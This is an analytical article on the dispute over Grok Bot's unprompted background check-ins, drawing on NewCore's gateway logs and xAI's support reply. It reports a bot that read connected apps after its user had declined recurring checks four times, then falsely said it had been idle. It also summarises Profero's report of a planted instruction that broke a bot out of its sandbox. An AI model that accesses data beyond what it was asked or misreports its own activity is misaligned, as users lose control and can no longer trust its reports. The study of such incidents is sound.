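# xAI's defense of Grok Bot's background check-ins as a designed feature

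## How Grok Bot works and how it starts tasks by itself

Grok Bot is an AI agent for office work that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, launched on 11 August 2026. A user creates one or more bots, gives each a job, and signs them in to services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub, where they read and write on the user's behalf. In November 2026 the security company NewCore reported that Grok Bot had tried to read employees' email, calendars and other work apps without being asked. xAI's support team answered that these were automatic background check-ins, in which a bot looks for work it could offer to do. NewCore researcher Ido Hoorvitch replied that xAI had barely told users about the checks, never asked them, and given them no way to turn the checks off. Much of the argument depends on where a bot runs, whose access rights it uses and what starts it.

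The company called itself SpaceXAI in its launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), and SpaceXSI in its documentation by November, though many people still write xAI. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, also has a large part in the product. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor shortly before the launch, according to InfoQ's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents*, and O'Reilly described Grok Bot as the first result of the pairing. Users sign in with a Cursor account, and company administrators manage the product from Cursor's web dashboard. In September, SpaceXSI (2026) announced that it had rebuilt the companies' combined customer support operation around Grok Bot. The documentation's recurring phrase "Cursor's servers" therefore refers to machines inside the same corporate group as xAI.

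### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. It does nothing between messages, and a bad answer does little harm until somebody acts on it. An agent adds a program that can carry out the language model's requests. The model outputs a structured request, such as one to list today's calendar events, and the program runs it and returns the result to the model. The model then outputs another request, a message to the user, or nothing further. A turn is one such cycle, in which the bot takes in its context, decides what to do and may call an app.

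Copes (2026) writes in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, an independent guide to the product, that most assistants "sit idle until you send a message". Grok Bot keeps files, browser logins and memory between turns and continues working after the user leaves. xAI's early examples were largely clerical. One bot entered notes from sales calls in the customer database, and another processed invoices that arrived in Gmail.

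The day after the launch, eWeek argued in *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) that the important change for IT departments was the authority they were giving the agent. An agent that can sign in to business systems may inherit access to customer records, email and internal tools, so a buyer needs to know which identity the agent uses, which actions require approval, and how to revoke its access.

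### Where the bots run

All of a user's bots share one cloud computer, a virtual machine that hibernates when idle. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* calls the program on the employee's laptop or phone a "thin client", used only for chatting, reviewing results and approving actions. According to the FAQ in Cursor's *Grok Bot*, closing the app, the laptop or the phone does not stop "a background turn or a routine".

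xAI's *Grok Bot security* sets out the route in more detail. The app sends a user's message to Cursor's servers. From there, work that needs a browser or a command line runs on the cloud computer, prompts go to whichever company runs the language model, and calls to connected apps go out to the services concerned. Those calls leave from Cursor's servers. When a bot reads a calendar through a connected app, then, the employee's laptop takes no part in it.

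Some press reports wrongly place the bots on employees' computers. Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026), a French news summary written by AI agents, placed them on two employees' laptops. A headline on the French site Developpez.com, *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*, also said they were installed on employees' computers. Readers of either might wrongly think that closing the laptop would stop the bots.

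A bot can reach the user's computer only by running commands there through the desktop app. xAI gives this capability its own setting, and by default the bot must ask before every command.

### What connecting an app does

A connected app is a service the user has signed in to so that the bot can use it with the user's access rights. McAteer (2026), in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, described needing only to search the catalog for X, click on it, and sign in on the page that opened in his browser. He saw this ease as the product's real novelty, since comparable agents had required users to edit configuration files or paste in credentials.

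The sign-in page uses a standard called OAuth. The user logs in at the service and approves the connection, and the service issues an access token, a string of characters that works as a key to that user's account. Cursor stores the token on its own servers. In a typical case, a user adds the plugin for Railway, a cloud hosting company, authorizes it through OAuth, and can then have bots deploy and configure Railway systems from a chat.

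Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an app publish a list of operations, such as "list events" or "send message", that a language model can call. An MCP server is the program that publishes the list and carries out the calls.

The bot never receives the token. It specifies an operation, Cursor's servers make the call with the stored token, and the bot gets back only the result. This prevents the bot from accidentally pasting the token into a chat or saving it in a file, but it doesn't limit what the token gives access to.

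The calendar service treats the bot's request as the user's own because the token represents the user's account. Bots, in xAI's words, "act as the signed-in member". They have no separate machine identity and can never have more access than the person they belong to. Connectors that a team manages centrally are an exception, since they may run on the team's credentials. A service can usually identify which client program a token belongs to, so its logs may show that a call came through Grok Bot. But an ordinary call doesn't include the reason the bot made it. Google's servers apply the same permissions to a request for today's events whether or not the user asked for them. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the turn began, and that information originates with xAI.

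All of a user's bots also share her connections. If she connects Gmail for one bot, every other bot she runs can use it too, as Cursor explains in *Work with Grok Bot*.

### What starts a turn

The simplest trigger is a message from the user. It takes priority over the bot's background work and can redirect a turn already under way.

A routine is a recurring task that the user has set up or agreed to. It runs on a schedule ("every weekday at 8:00") or after an event, such as a new message in a particular Slack channel. McAteer set up a support bot that checked for new customer tickets every fifteen minutes, or 96 times a day if it runs around the clock. The user can read a routine's instruction and pause or delete the routine. Bots can also start one another's turns by passing on work, but something else has to start the first turn.

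In a background check-in, xAI's servers start the turn without a message or a routine, and the bot looks for work to offer. The launch post had promised something similar, bots that become "more proactive" over time.

A check-in differs from a routine in that the user has given no instruction covering that particular piece of reading. The distinction doesn't depend on how often or at what hour the bot acts. McAteer's support bot may well query the ticket system at three in the morning, but that query is still prompted, because he told the bot to make it. Much of the disagreement between xAI and NewCore is about whether an earlier, more general permission covers the reading done in a check-in.

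### A check-in, step by step

Suppose an employee has connected Google Calendar and has a bot that helps her with client accounts. It is early morning, her laptop is shut, and she hasn't set up a routine. The following check-in is hypothetical.

1. xAI's servers start a turn. The support team's reply to NewCore confirms that such turns begin automatically. The hour is invented, and the example assumes nothing about how often they occur.
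2. The server supplies the model with the bot's job, the recent conversation and the bot's memory. Cursor confirms that bots retain preferences, important facts and summaries of earlier work. That a check-in opens by loading them is an assumption, though a turn without them would have little to go on.
3. The model requests today's calendar events. Cursor's servers send the request to Google under the employee's token, and Google returns the events. xAI documents this route for connected apps in general; that the model would turn to the calendar before email or Slack is a guess.
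4. The model compares the events with what it has in memory. Say she has a client meeting at ten and once asked for a one-page briefing before such meetings. The bot posts a message offering to write one. An offer of this kind fits the purpose that xAI's support team gave, but how the model judges that an offer is worth making is unconfirmed.
5. If the calendar holds nothing of use, the turn ends and the bot posts no message. This step is also an assumption.

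In this example, Grok Bot has to look at the employee's calendar before it can offer the briefing, so she can decline the briefing but has no chance to decline the look at her calendar.

### Reading, writing and asking first

A read request fetches data from an app, such as today's events, unread messages or the open issues in a code repository. A write request changes something, for example by sending a message, moving a meeting or deleting a file. Makers of agents commonly regard writing as more dangerous. The French company Mistral builds this distinction into its own agent, and in *Safety and approvals* it lists an app's read-only functions separately from those that create, update, delete, send or post, which it describes as higher risk.

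xAI's rule is looser than a flat ban on unapproved changes. A second model, Auto Review, checks each action before the bot takes it, and most actions then "run on their own", as the company puts it in *Approvals, security, and privacy*. When Auto Review finds that an action needs consent, the bot shows a card in the chat with the proposed operation and its inputs, and waits. The user can allow the action once, allow similar ones from then on, or refuse. A refusal holds until the user sends another message. Users can also write rules of their own in plain words, for example to ask first before sending any external email, and a matching action then always produces a card.

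xAI tells users to set explicit limits on certain actions, nearly all of them write actions, including sending messages, publishing, paying, deleting data, changing permissions and accepting legal terms. It advises cautious users to start with "read-only tasks and draft outputs". xAI does not claim that Auto Review catches everything. The reviewer is a language model, and xAI recommends using it in addition to narrow access rights and clear instructions. Users can switch Auto Review off, unless an administrator has locked it on, and the bot then acts without the check.

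Grok Bot has extra safeguards for work that the user did not start in the chat. An approval card from a routine or other background work expires after 30 minutes, and the bot does not take the action. If a bot has its own email address and writes a message that the user did not request in chat, the message stays a draft until the user presses Send. Both safeguards apply to actions that need consent, which in practice are mostly actions that change something. A request for today's calendar changes nothing, so Auto Review would probably allow it without a card at any hour.

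## What NewCore recorded and what xAI's support team replied

NewCore sells a gateway, software that sits between AI agents and the work apps they use and can hold, log or refuse each request. Two NewCore employees were running Grok Bot with their apps connected through the gateway. Over five days it logged 31 requests from the bots to read the employees' calendars, email, Slack, Notion and GitHub. NewCore says neither employee had asked for any of them. The company raised the matter with Grok Bot's support team on 4 November 2026, and Hoorvitch (some reports write Horowitz) made the findings public on 17 November.

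The two bots made 31 requests in five days, or about three per bot per day, but a single background check-in can produce several requests. If every check-in sent one request to each of the five services, six or seven check-ins would account for the total. If each made only one request, xAI's servers woke the bots 31 times. One bot could also have made far more requests than the other.

### How the gateway stopped the requests

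Cursor's servers normally call Google or Slack directly, so a gateway can intervene only if the user connects the bot to the gateway and lets the gateway hold the connections to the apps. A request for today's calendar events then goes first to the gateway, which can pass it on or block it.

NewCore's gateway held each of the 31 requests and alerted the employee whose account the bot was trying to read. The employee had three minutes to approve. After that the request expired, and the bot got no data.

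The bots therefore tried to read the accounts and failed. *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés* wrongly states in its headline that they accessed the data. The phrase "unapproved actions" in the headline of Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) is less precise than it could be, since all 31 were read requests.

But it was NewCore's gateway that stopped the requests, and most Grok Bot customers presumably have nothing like it. Le Fil IA writes that without the gateway, the attempts would have succeeded and the employees would not have known. NewCore did not observe this, but it is likely, since the services would have treated the requests as the employees' own.

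Some of the requests came while an employee's laptop was shut, or late at night while the employee slept. The timing shows that nobody was typing an instruction at that moment, but it doesn't rule out a forgotten routine, since a shut laptop doesn't stop one. Ruling that out depends on NewCore's own account and on what xAI's support team later told NewCore.

The gateway probably affected the count as well. It could have added requests, because a bot that gets no answer from the calendar may try again or turn to email. But it could also have prevented some, because an answer often gives a bot more to fetch. For example, a bot that receives a list of unread messages may open several of them. The total of 31 is therefore a poor measure of how much a bot would read without the gateway.

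### The declined offers and the denial

The claims that Grok Bot ignored orders and then lied about it come from the second bot's conversation with the employee who owned it. The bot offered four times to take on recurring work, and the employee declined each time. It answered that it would not set the work up and would stop suggesting recurring checks. About 15 hours later, it sent read requests to every app the employee had connected. When the employee asked whether it had accessed anything, the bot checked twice and replied that it had been idle overnight from Thursday to Friday.

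Accounts differ on what the employee had told the bot. Le Fil IA writes of four orders to stop acting on its own initiative, and Ubergizmo also says that the bot ignores commands to stop. But the bot answered that it wouldn't set up what it had offered and would stop suggesting it, which fits four declined offers better than orders to stop reading the employee's email.

Taken literally, the bot's promise was only to stop making a certain kind of offer, so a check-in that ends without an offer doesn't break it. The bot couldn't have kept a broader promise, because the model that writes the chat replies can't turn off the check-ins. But once a check-in had begun, the bot could have avoided calling any apps if the four refusals were part of its context that night.

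The employee still had good reason to feel misled. A person who has refused recurring checks four times and then hears that the bot will stop proposing them will conclude that none are running. xAI was already running its own checks, and nothing in the bot's answer hinted at them.

NewCore attributes the bot's denial to missing records rather than concealment, saying that the background calls did not appear in the chat history or in the logs the bot could read. A language model has no memory of its earlier turns beyond what the surrounding software gives it, such as the conversation so far, saved notes or a log file. If a check-in isn't recorded in any of these, a model answering a question the next morning cannot tell that it happened. The bot looked for records of activity, found none, and told the employee that there had been no activity.

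The answer was still false, and an empty log didn't justify the bot's certainty. The bot could truthfully have said that it had no record of any activity, which would have given an employee a reason to look elsewhere. An employee who is told that the bot was idle will probably drop the matter.

Le Fil IA claims more broadly that the requests did not appear in Grok's own logs. NewCore's explanation covers only the records the bot can access. Cursor's servers made the calls, so xAI may well hold records of them that neither the bot nor the employee can see.

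The gateway may also explain some of the silence, since none of the 31 requests returned any data and these check-ins gave the bots little to base an offer on. Without a gateway, an employee might have woken to an offer of help with a meeting and guessed that the bot had looked at the calendar. NewCore's recording cannot show how often an offer like this reveals a successful check-in.

### The exchange with support

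xAI's support team answered on 5 November, the day after NewCore's report. As NewCore relays the reply, the team explained the requests as automatic background check-ins, in which the bot looks for work it could offer to do. On this explanation the two bots had worked as xAI intended.

The gateway's log could not show what had started the turns. One of the employees might have set up a routine and forgotten it, an attacker might have slipped an instruction into an email that the bot had read earlier, or the software might have malfunctioned. The support team's reply settled the question by calling the requests check-ins, which meant that they came from xAI's own servers.

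Hoorvitch accepts that part of the answer. Ubergizmo, citing his post, reports that the behavior stems from the product's core design and that there is no conventional bug to patch. xAI and NewCore therefore agree on how the requests came about but disagree on whether xAI had adequate permission from users to make them.

On 12 November, eight days after NewCore's report, a "proactive messages" setting appeared in the Cursor dashboard. It is on by default, and a team's administrators can turn it off to stop the check-ins. xAI may have added the setting because of NewCore's complaint, or may already have been working on it.

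NewCore published its findings five days later. Le Fil IA wrote the same day that it remained to be seen whether xAI would acknowledge the anomaly and correct the fault. The support team had already acknowledged the behavior but described it as normal operation, and administrators already had the switch.

NewCore is the only source for what the support team wrote. Ubergizmo reports that company representatives did not respond to requests for comment, so the support team's reply is xAI's main statement about the incident. It is weaker evidence of company policy than a signed statement would be, and a bot may have drafted it, since xAI has built its customer support around Grok Bot.

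There are still good reasons to believe NewCore's account. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), which appeared two months before the exchange, lists "work that starts without a prompt" among the things the company had designed for. The new dashboard setting also turns off the kind of activity the reply described, and any administrator can look up the setting without relying on NewCore.

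### How far the evidence reaches

NewCore had a commercial reason to publish. Its product caught the requests, and the obvious lesson, that a company needs its own record of what its agents do, is also the argument for buying a gateway. Le Fil IA drew that lesson explicitly, writing that the audit log must be kept outside the agent. This interest gives little reason to suspect that NewCore invented the requests, but more reason to be wary of selective reporting, because NewCore chose which days to report and which conversation to quote.

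The support team's explanation supports NewCore's central claim, that Grok Bot starts turns by itself and asks connected apps for data during them. NewCore is the only source for the number of requests, the sleeping employee, the four refusals and the 15-hour gap. xAI could probably check the requests against its server records, and it has an obvious motive to correct any errors. Its silence therefore counts in NewCore's favor, but only slightly, because xAI answered no press questions at all.

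Two bots at one firm are enough to show that Grok Bot can behave this way, but they are little evidence of how often it does so for other customers, whose bots have different jobs and apps. The pattern NewCore saw also may not have lasted. SpaceXAI had released Grok Bot as a beta, and Profero, another security company, counted more than 240 version updates in a little over 75 days. At that rate, the bots could have gone through about 16 updates during NewCore's five days.

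The wide press coverage adds no further observations. Ubergizmo worked from Hoorvitch's post and Le Fil IA from an Ars Technica article about NewCore's findings, and neither describes a test of its own. *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, presents NewCore's work as one of three Israeli studies that found failings in Musk's AI tools. Its summary rightly says that the agents "tried" to reach email and calendars. The other two studies concern different problems, so the three do not confirm one another.

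Profero's study found that a single malicious instruction planted in a Grok Bot was enough to break out of the bot's isolated workspace and take full control of the server. From there, an attacker could copy saved browser cookies and take over connected services such as email and calendar. The same people's mail may be at risk as in NewCore's case, but Profero's scenario needs an attacker, while NewCore's bots were working normally. The other study, by the company Claroc, looked at apps that people had made with Grok Build, a separate xAI product. It found that 35,578 of 37,571 live apps were open to anyone without a password.

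NewCore received an explanation from xAI within a day, whereas Profero says the flaw it reported to xAI on 24 August was still open more than 75 days later and that it had received no substantive answer.

Another firm could properly repeat NewCore's test without much difficulty. It could route several bots' connections through any software that logs requests, set up no routines, send no messages, and compare a week with the proactive messages setting on against a week with it off. If it let some of the bots' requests through, using accounts filled with dummy data, it would also learn how much the bots read when they aren't blocked and how often a check-in ends in an offer.

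## The case that background check-ins are a designed feature

xAI's direct defense of the check-ins is short. On 5 November its support team told NewCore that the bots had been looking for work they could offer to do. That reply gives the check-ins a purpose, and xAI's other writing about Grok Bot supplies the makings of a fuller argument. A good colleague notices work before anyone asks. To notice it, she has to look where work turns up, which in an office mostly means the inbox, the calendar and the team chat. Grok Bot looks only in apps that the user has connected, and it asks before it changes anything in them. xAI had also advertised this kind of initiative since the day it launched the product.

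The support team stated only the purpose. The other steps in the argument are inferences from announcements that xAI wrote to promote or explain Grok Bot, and some of these inferences are stronger than others.

### Why a helpful bot would need to look

xAI itself compares Grok Bot to a colleague. Roman Ugarte led the bot's development, and his team took a "colleague-pilled" approach, according to ClawBeat's *How we built Grok Bot in a month* (2026), an AI-written summary of his interview with Lenny's Newsletter. They meant that the bot should complete a job rather than merely help with it. A product employee named Roman, presumably Ugarte, made the same point in the launch post, contrasting work that is 90% done with work that is 100% done. This philosophy lends the check-ins little direct support, because a bot can be very good at finishing an expense report without ever looking for one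 to do.

A remark by John Bai, who worked on the bot's character, comes closer. In a post quoted in Michael Tsai's blog entry *Grok Bot* (2026), Bai recalled that the original Grok Bot began as an exploration of an "ambient computer assistant". "Ambient" suggests a helper that is always around and doesn't wait to be called.

The best reason to want such a helper is that people forget things. An assistant that acts only on instructions can help only with work the user thinks to hand over. Help may be most useful with the work she has missed, such as a client's unanswered email or a meeting she hasn't prepared for. A routine catches some of this, but she has to foresee the problem to set one up.

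xAI's procurement experiment illustrates what reading can turn up. SpaceXSI gave Grok Bot access to data on what the company paid its suppliers, its contracts and its actual usage, and reported that the bot found more than $100,000 in direct savings. No bot could have found that money by chatting with an employee. But xAI's staff had pointed the bot at the data for this purpose. The result supports letting a bot read widely, and has little bearing on whether it should start reading by itself.

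A bot can also show some initiative without opening any app. In its launch post, SpaceXAI promised bots that would follow up on threads the user had dropped and pick up work from previous conversations. If those threads were conversations with the bot, it would need only its own chat history to do this. A bot invited into a Slack channel can also notice work there. In an illustration for the 1.0 release, a research bot asks for changes to advertising copy in a shared Slack thread, and a second bot takes the first pass. Everyone in the channel can see what the bots are responding to.

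The bot could instead start by asking, "Would you like me to look through your calendar each morning for meetings I could prepare?" It can make this offer of help without having seen the calendar. NewCore's second bot proposed recurring work four times, so Grok Bot is able to make offers much like this one.

xAI could fairly reply that general offers are less useful than specific ones. An employee who reads "I can check your calendar" has to imagine the benefit, while "you have a client at ten and no briefing" gives her something to accept or refuse on the spot. That is a real advantage, and it does depend on reading the calendar. So specific offers about things the user hasn't mentioned do require looking, but the bot could still get permission before it looks.

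### The limits on what a check-in can do

The claim that the bot looks only in apps the user has connected is not quite right for shared bots. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), the September announcement of bots that several colleagues share, explains that each person can connect plugins or the team can configure them for everyone. An employee might therefore work with a bot that reads Notion or Salesforce through a connection someone else set up, possibly an administrator. The claim is still partly right, because a bot can't read services that nobody has linked to it.

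Other descriptions of Grok Bot support the claim that it asks before it changes anything, at least for the most consequential actions. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026), a guide for small teams, describes bots that stop for approval before sending, publishing, paying or deleting. Ubergizmo, which is critical of the check-ins, also accepts that the bot asks before writing data to an app. The claim doesn't hold for every change, because Auto Review lets most actions through without a card. But all 31 requests NewCore recorded were read requests, as one would expect if a check-in is meant to end in an offer.

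xAI's best answer to the worry that Grok Bot might rearrange a calendar overnight is that the bot offers to do the work and the user decides whether it goes ahead. The user does not decide whether the bot does the reading that comes before the offer.

### What xAI had announced, and when

In August, SpaceXAI wrote that bots would become more proactive over time, "picking up work before you need to ask". It also said they were always on, signed in to the tools people already use, and worked across their inboxes. The Star's *SpaceXAI unveils Grok bot to work like a team of AI agents* (2026), a Bloomberg report published the next day, repeated the company's examples of bots drafting sales emails overnight and pulling receipts from email. Anyone who followed the launch should have expected that a bot could be active in an inbox at night.

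The September design essay is weaker support than its subtitle suggests. The subtitle's phrase "work that starts without a prompt" sounds like a description of check-ins, but in the essay SpaceXAI uses the idea to introduce routines. The user defines a routine once, and the chat transcript then shows what ran. The company says a session can also start from a schedule, an event or another bot, but it doesn't list check-ins initiated by its own servers.

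An example conversation in the essay itself follows a different model of initiative. A user asks a bot to check in with her other bots and gets a useful summary. After seeing this sample of the work, she asks for the same thing every morning, and the bot creates a routine.

The essay's illustrations support xAI's case somewhat better. In one, a bot reports that three emails are left in the inbox and two need a reply that day. Another bot has concluded that a customer is "wobbling" and has drafted a message to send on Thursday. Both bots have evidently done some reading before writing. But the same illustration includes a routine called "Inbox cleanup", scheduled for 6 p.m. on weekdays, so a reader could reasonably suppose that the user had asked for all of this work.

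The clearest announcement is SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), dated 2 November, two days before NewCore contacted support. It describes bots that notice when something needs doing and "offer to take it on". The support team explained the check-ins in almost exactly the same way three days later, so it is hard to believe that they invented the explanation to cover a malfunction.

The release date of version 1.0 is uncertain. *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, published by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 on 12 November, reports that version 1.0 came out in the early hours of that day and lists finding work on its own initiative among the new abilities. In the United States, it was still 11 November. xAI may have posted the announcement on the 2nd and released the software later, or one of the dates may be wrong. If the later release date is right, version 1.0 and the proactive messages setting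 arrived within about a day of each other, and the setting may have been part of the release rather than a response to NewCore.

On either date, the announcement probably came too late to give NewCore's employees advance notice. The second bot claimed to have been idle overnight from a Thursday to a Friday. If that night fell before NewCore's report on Wednesday, 4 November, it was 29–30 October at the latest. The check-ins would then have been running in the beta, before xAI described them as a feature of version 1.0. That leaves the August post, which is much less specific, as the main public warning.

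### Whether the announcements implied unprompted reading

xAI's case here is stronger than a search for the missing sentence would suggest. The company publicly promised more than check-ins. The subtitle of the 1.0 post promises bots that "take on work without being asked", and the August wording also suggests doing the work rather than merely offering to. Someone who has accepted that a bot may start a job uninvited can hardly be shocked that it read something first. Even the more modest promises assume some reading. To nudge a stalled handoff, as the launch post has bots doing, a bot must find out that the handoff has stalled, and the evidence will often be in email or Slack.

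NewCore's supporters can answer that the same sentences can be read innocently, as describing bots that act only on what a user has started. In a launch notice on Cursor's forum, SpaceXAI told people to give a bot a task, shut the computer and pick up the conversation later. In the company's detailed examples, from sales notes to invoices, a team had set up a bot to do the job. The August promise of more proactive bots appears under a heading about trusting them with more over time, which suggests that bots will take more initiative as the user hands over more. A user could take all this literally and still expect a new bot, or one whose offers she keeps refusing, to leave her email alone.

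According to Ubergizmo, xAI's documentation and a changelog briefly mention automatic check-ins and background wakes without stating that these reach into connected apps. This vagueness is harder to excuse in documentation than in a launch post, where it is normal because readers want to know what the product is for. A careful administrator would go to the documentation to find out what "proactive" means in practice.

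An attentive reader could have predicted the check-ins from the announcements, especially after 2 November, but only through several steps of inference. Someone whose employer chose the product may never have read a launch post. xAI can fairly say that it made its aim public, but it has a much weaker claim to have told people how the bot would pursue that aim.

### Whether users benefit from unprompted offers

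xAI's published evidence that the feature is useful consists mostly of anecdotes. In the launch post, an operations employee named Emma recalls checking on her bots every 15 minutes at first, until they asked her why she had so many questions. She later left them alone and found that the results kept improving. A salesman named Bennett demonstrated a workflow once and trusts it to "run forever". Both work for the company that sells the product, and Bennett is praising a task he taught the bot. Neither mentions an unprompted offer from a bot.

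The design essay refers to user research, though SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of participants or describe a comparison group. The designers tried showing a short description of what the bot was doing at each moment. Once people could see one step, they wanted to see the others, mainly to be reassured that the bot was still working and on the right track. The designers settled on an animated avatar that shows when the bot is active and displays the current action when someone hovers over it.

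This research was about work in progress, so it applies only loosely to check-ins, but it suggests that people like to know what a bot is doing. xAI could answer that these users wanted reassurance about a job they were waiting for, and that nobody is waiting for a check-in. But a person who wants to follow a task she assigned would probably want at least as much information about reading the bot does without being asked.

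Early enthusiasm is also an uncertain guide. ClawBeat reports that Ugarte's team personally introduced nearly 300 of the first users to the product. Unlike most later customers, those people had someone to ask when a bot did something odd.

A proper trial would have to measure the fraction *p* of offers a user accepts, the *b* minutes an accepted offer saves her, and the *c* minutes of attention a declined one takes. The offers save her time on average when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). To use invented figures, if an accepted offer saves ten minutes and a declined one takes one minute, she needs to accept more than one offer in eleven. If each declined offer breaks her concentration and takes five minutes, she needs to accept more than one in three. The employee at NewCore accepted none of four, but four offers to one person are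 far too few to estimate a rate.

On these numbers xAI could easily be right that the feature saves people time. But the calculation includes only the check-ins that end in an offer, and the bot may read just as much email when it finds nothing useful. Any objection a user has to the reading applies to every check-in, while she benefits only from the offers she accepts. A trial that randomly assigned employees to bots with or without check-ins could measure the time saved, but the employees would still have to know about the reading before they could say whether the saving was worth it.

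McAteer got much of the benefit in another way. He asked a bot to review his posts on X and his interests, then choose relevant news for a daily brief. Because he had chosen what the bot would read, he gave up the chance that it would find something useful in a place he hadn't thought to send it. The case for check-ins depends on how valuable those extra finds are, and xAI has given no figures for them.

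Tsai doesn't trust xAI with his data but guesses that most people will "throw caution to the wind" to get results. If he is right, Grok Bot could sell well even if its customers haven't decided whether it should read their email unprompted.

### Bug or feature

A bug is behavior that a program's makers did not intend. The check-ins are a feature by that definition, because the support team described them as one, xAI announced the corresponding ability at about the same time, and administrators can now turn it on or off.

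A designed feature can still malfunction, as when a car's automatic braking reacts to a shadow. xAI's support team confirmed that the company intends bots to wake up and look for work. That doesn't show that anyone at xAI intended a bot to try every connected app some 15 hours after its owner had declined recurring checks for the fourth time, and it is hard to see why anyone would have wanted the bot to tell her it had been idle. xAI could defend the check-ins and still treat both behaviors as faults to fix.

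The larger difficulty for xAI is that designing a feature on purpose does not mean users agreed to it. If a travel site adds insurance to every order through a box ticked in advance, the software works as its designers intended, but a customer who finds the charge on her bill can still object that she never chose it. Hoorvitch similarly objects that xAI built Grok Bot to look around without asking.

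Calling the check-ins a feature also gives xAI more to answer for, because it can't say, as it could after a malfunction, that nobody chose to have bots look through users' apps by default. The design essay gives a plausible reason for not asking users first. The designers judged each element by whether it helped people delegate or gave them one more thing to manage, and concluded that "the interface should ask less of the person". This makes sense for individual reads, since an employee who had to approve every read of her calendar would soon approve them without looking. But it would take her only a few seconds to answer a single question, when she sets up the bot, about whether it may look through her apps for work to suggest.

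## The case that users were not properly told or asked

Hoorvitch accepts xAI's explanation that the check-ins are deliberate, and his complaint depends on it. If they were a flaw, xAI could fix them, and the fix would protect even users who had never heard of the problem. Because xAI intends them, a user who doesn't want a bot reading her email while she sleeps has to find out that it may do so and needs a way to refuse.

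He complains that xAI gave new users too little notice of the check-ins, omitted from its documentation that they access connected apps, and gave users no control over them. On 12 November, administrators got a switch to turn check-ins off, which partly addresses the complaint about control. The other two complaints would matter even if the switch had existed from the start, because users wouldn't look for a way to turn off something they didn't know about.

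His premise needs a qualification, because xAI could change the design. Keeping check-ins off until a user turns them on, for example, would protect people as well as any patch. But a company that thinks its product is working correctly has little reason to hurry, and until xAI changes the design, users depend on what the company tells them.

### The onboarding message

A new user gets her first notice during setup. According to Ubergizmo, the bot displays a brief message saying that it continues working while she is away and interacts with connected apps. The message scrolls off the screen quickly (Ubergizmo doesn't say how quickly), and she doesn't have to agree to anything.

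Both statements are true, and a defender of xAI could add that together they describe what happened at NewCore. xAI also put the message in the setup process, where users are more likely to see it than on a help page.

The same two statements could describe a bot finishing a sales report that its user assigned before dinner, and most people will probably picture something like that. xAI had encouraged this reading. In the launch post, SpaceXAI said bots have their own computer in the cloud "so jobs do not stall", which implies that someone has already started the job. According to Ubergizmo, the message omits that the system will start background turns by itself and use third-party connections in them without a direct prompt from the user.

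Ubergizmo paraphrases the message, and small differences in wording would matter. A promise to "keep working" while the user is out suggests an unfinished task. A promise to look for things to do would be much closer to a warning, though the user still might not guess that the bot would search her email to find them.

The message disappears quickly, but that is a lesser problem, because a user could study those two statements for an hour and still not learn about the check-ins. If the message is part of the chat, she could presumably scroll back to it, but she would need a reason to.

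Not asking users to agree to the check-ins is harder to defend, because xAI does ask them about other things. Users must accept third-party terms to add a bot that someone else has shared, as Cursor explains, and by default a bot needs approval for each command it runs on the user's own computer. Grok Bot may also ask a user who has been away for a long time whether to keep her routines running, and pause them if she doesn't answer. xAI says it asks this to control usage, so the question concerns cost more than privacy. Still, xAI had a way to ask users about background work, and used it for routines they had set up themselves.

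### The help pages in September and November

Two sets of help pages were online well before NewCore wrote to support on 4 November. xAI's own set dates from 11 August, the day of the launch, according to *xAI Docs* (2026) by Tech Dev Notes, a website that tracks software releases. The 14 new pages covered subjects from routines and approvals to troubleshooting, and none of their titles referred to check-ins or proactive bots. Cursor's set followed on 1 September, according to the same site's *Cursor Docs* (2026).

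Ubergizmo's version of Hoorvitch's second complaint allows for the brief mentions of check-ins and background wakes in the documentation and the changelog, a running list of product changes. This makes it milder than a claim that the documentation never mentions the check-ins.

Cursor's main page on working with bots, as it stood on 2 September, is consistent with the blunter claim that users were not told about the check-ins. It covers the ordinary triggers, from a user's message to a request from another bot, and refers in passing to "background work". It does not mention check-ins, or any turn that xAI's servers start without one of those triggers.

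xAI's pages from November are no more informative on this point. xAI's *Skills and routines*, last updated on 19 November, repeats much of Cursor's September text, but with a longer list of events that can start a routine. Cursor had given Slack and GitHub as examples. xAI now also named Linear, Sentry and PagerDuty, three services that software teams use to track tasks and faults, along with emails to the bot's own address and webhooks, which are automatic signals from other programs. So somebody had gone over the account of what can set a bot to work, and check-ins were still missing from it. By then two weeks had passed since the support team explained them to NewCore, and two days since NewCore published its findings.

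xAI's *Settings and notifications* dates from 13 November, the day after the proactive messages setting appeared. xAI notes there that spell-checking is on by default, but doesn't mention proactive messages. The omission has a partial excuse, because the page covers the settings in a member's own app and the new switch belongs to administrators. But on the same page xAI does tell members what they will see when an administrator locks another setting, the one that routes a bot's web traffic through their desktop.

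The wording most favorable to xAI is in its *Frequently asked questions*, last updated on 12 November. Like Cursor, xAI uses the phrase "a background turn or routine", which implies that a background turn is different from a routine. The page also mentions "work that started without you". A reader who already knew about check-ins would see that both phrases could cover them. Anyone else would probably take a background turn to be a task left running. They would also have no reason to suspect a third kind of work that starts without the user, because xAI gives two examples, a routine and a message from another bot.

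A user worried about privacy would probably turn first to the same FAQ's question about how Grok Bot handles data. xAI's answer covers account settings, the use of data for training, and cloud storage, but not when a bot may read her apps.

These pages don't prove Ubergizmo wrong, because the mentions it describes may be in the changelog or on another help page. The copy of Cursor's page is from early September, so it may not match what the page contained two months later. xAI could have added a line about check-ins in October, but then it would be odd for the November pages to lack one.

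Accounts differ on whether the documentation mentions check-ins at all. Either way, xAI and Cursor left them out of their main explanations of how bots start work, in September and again in November. Ubergizmo reports some mention of check-ins, but none that connects them with a user's apps.

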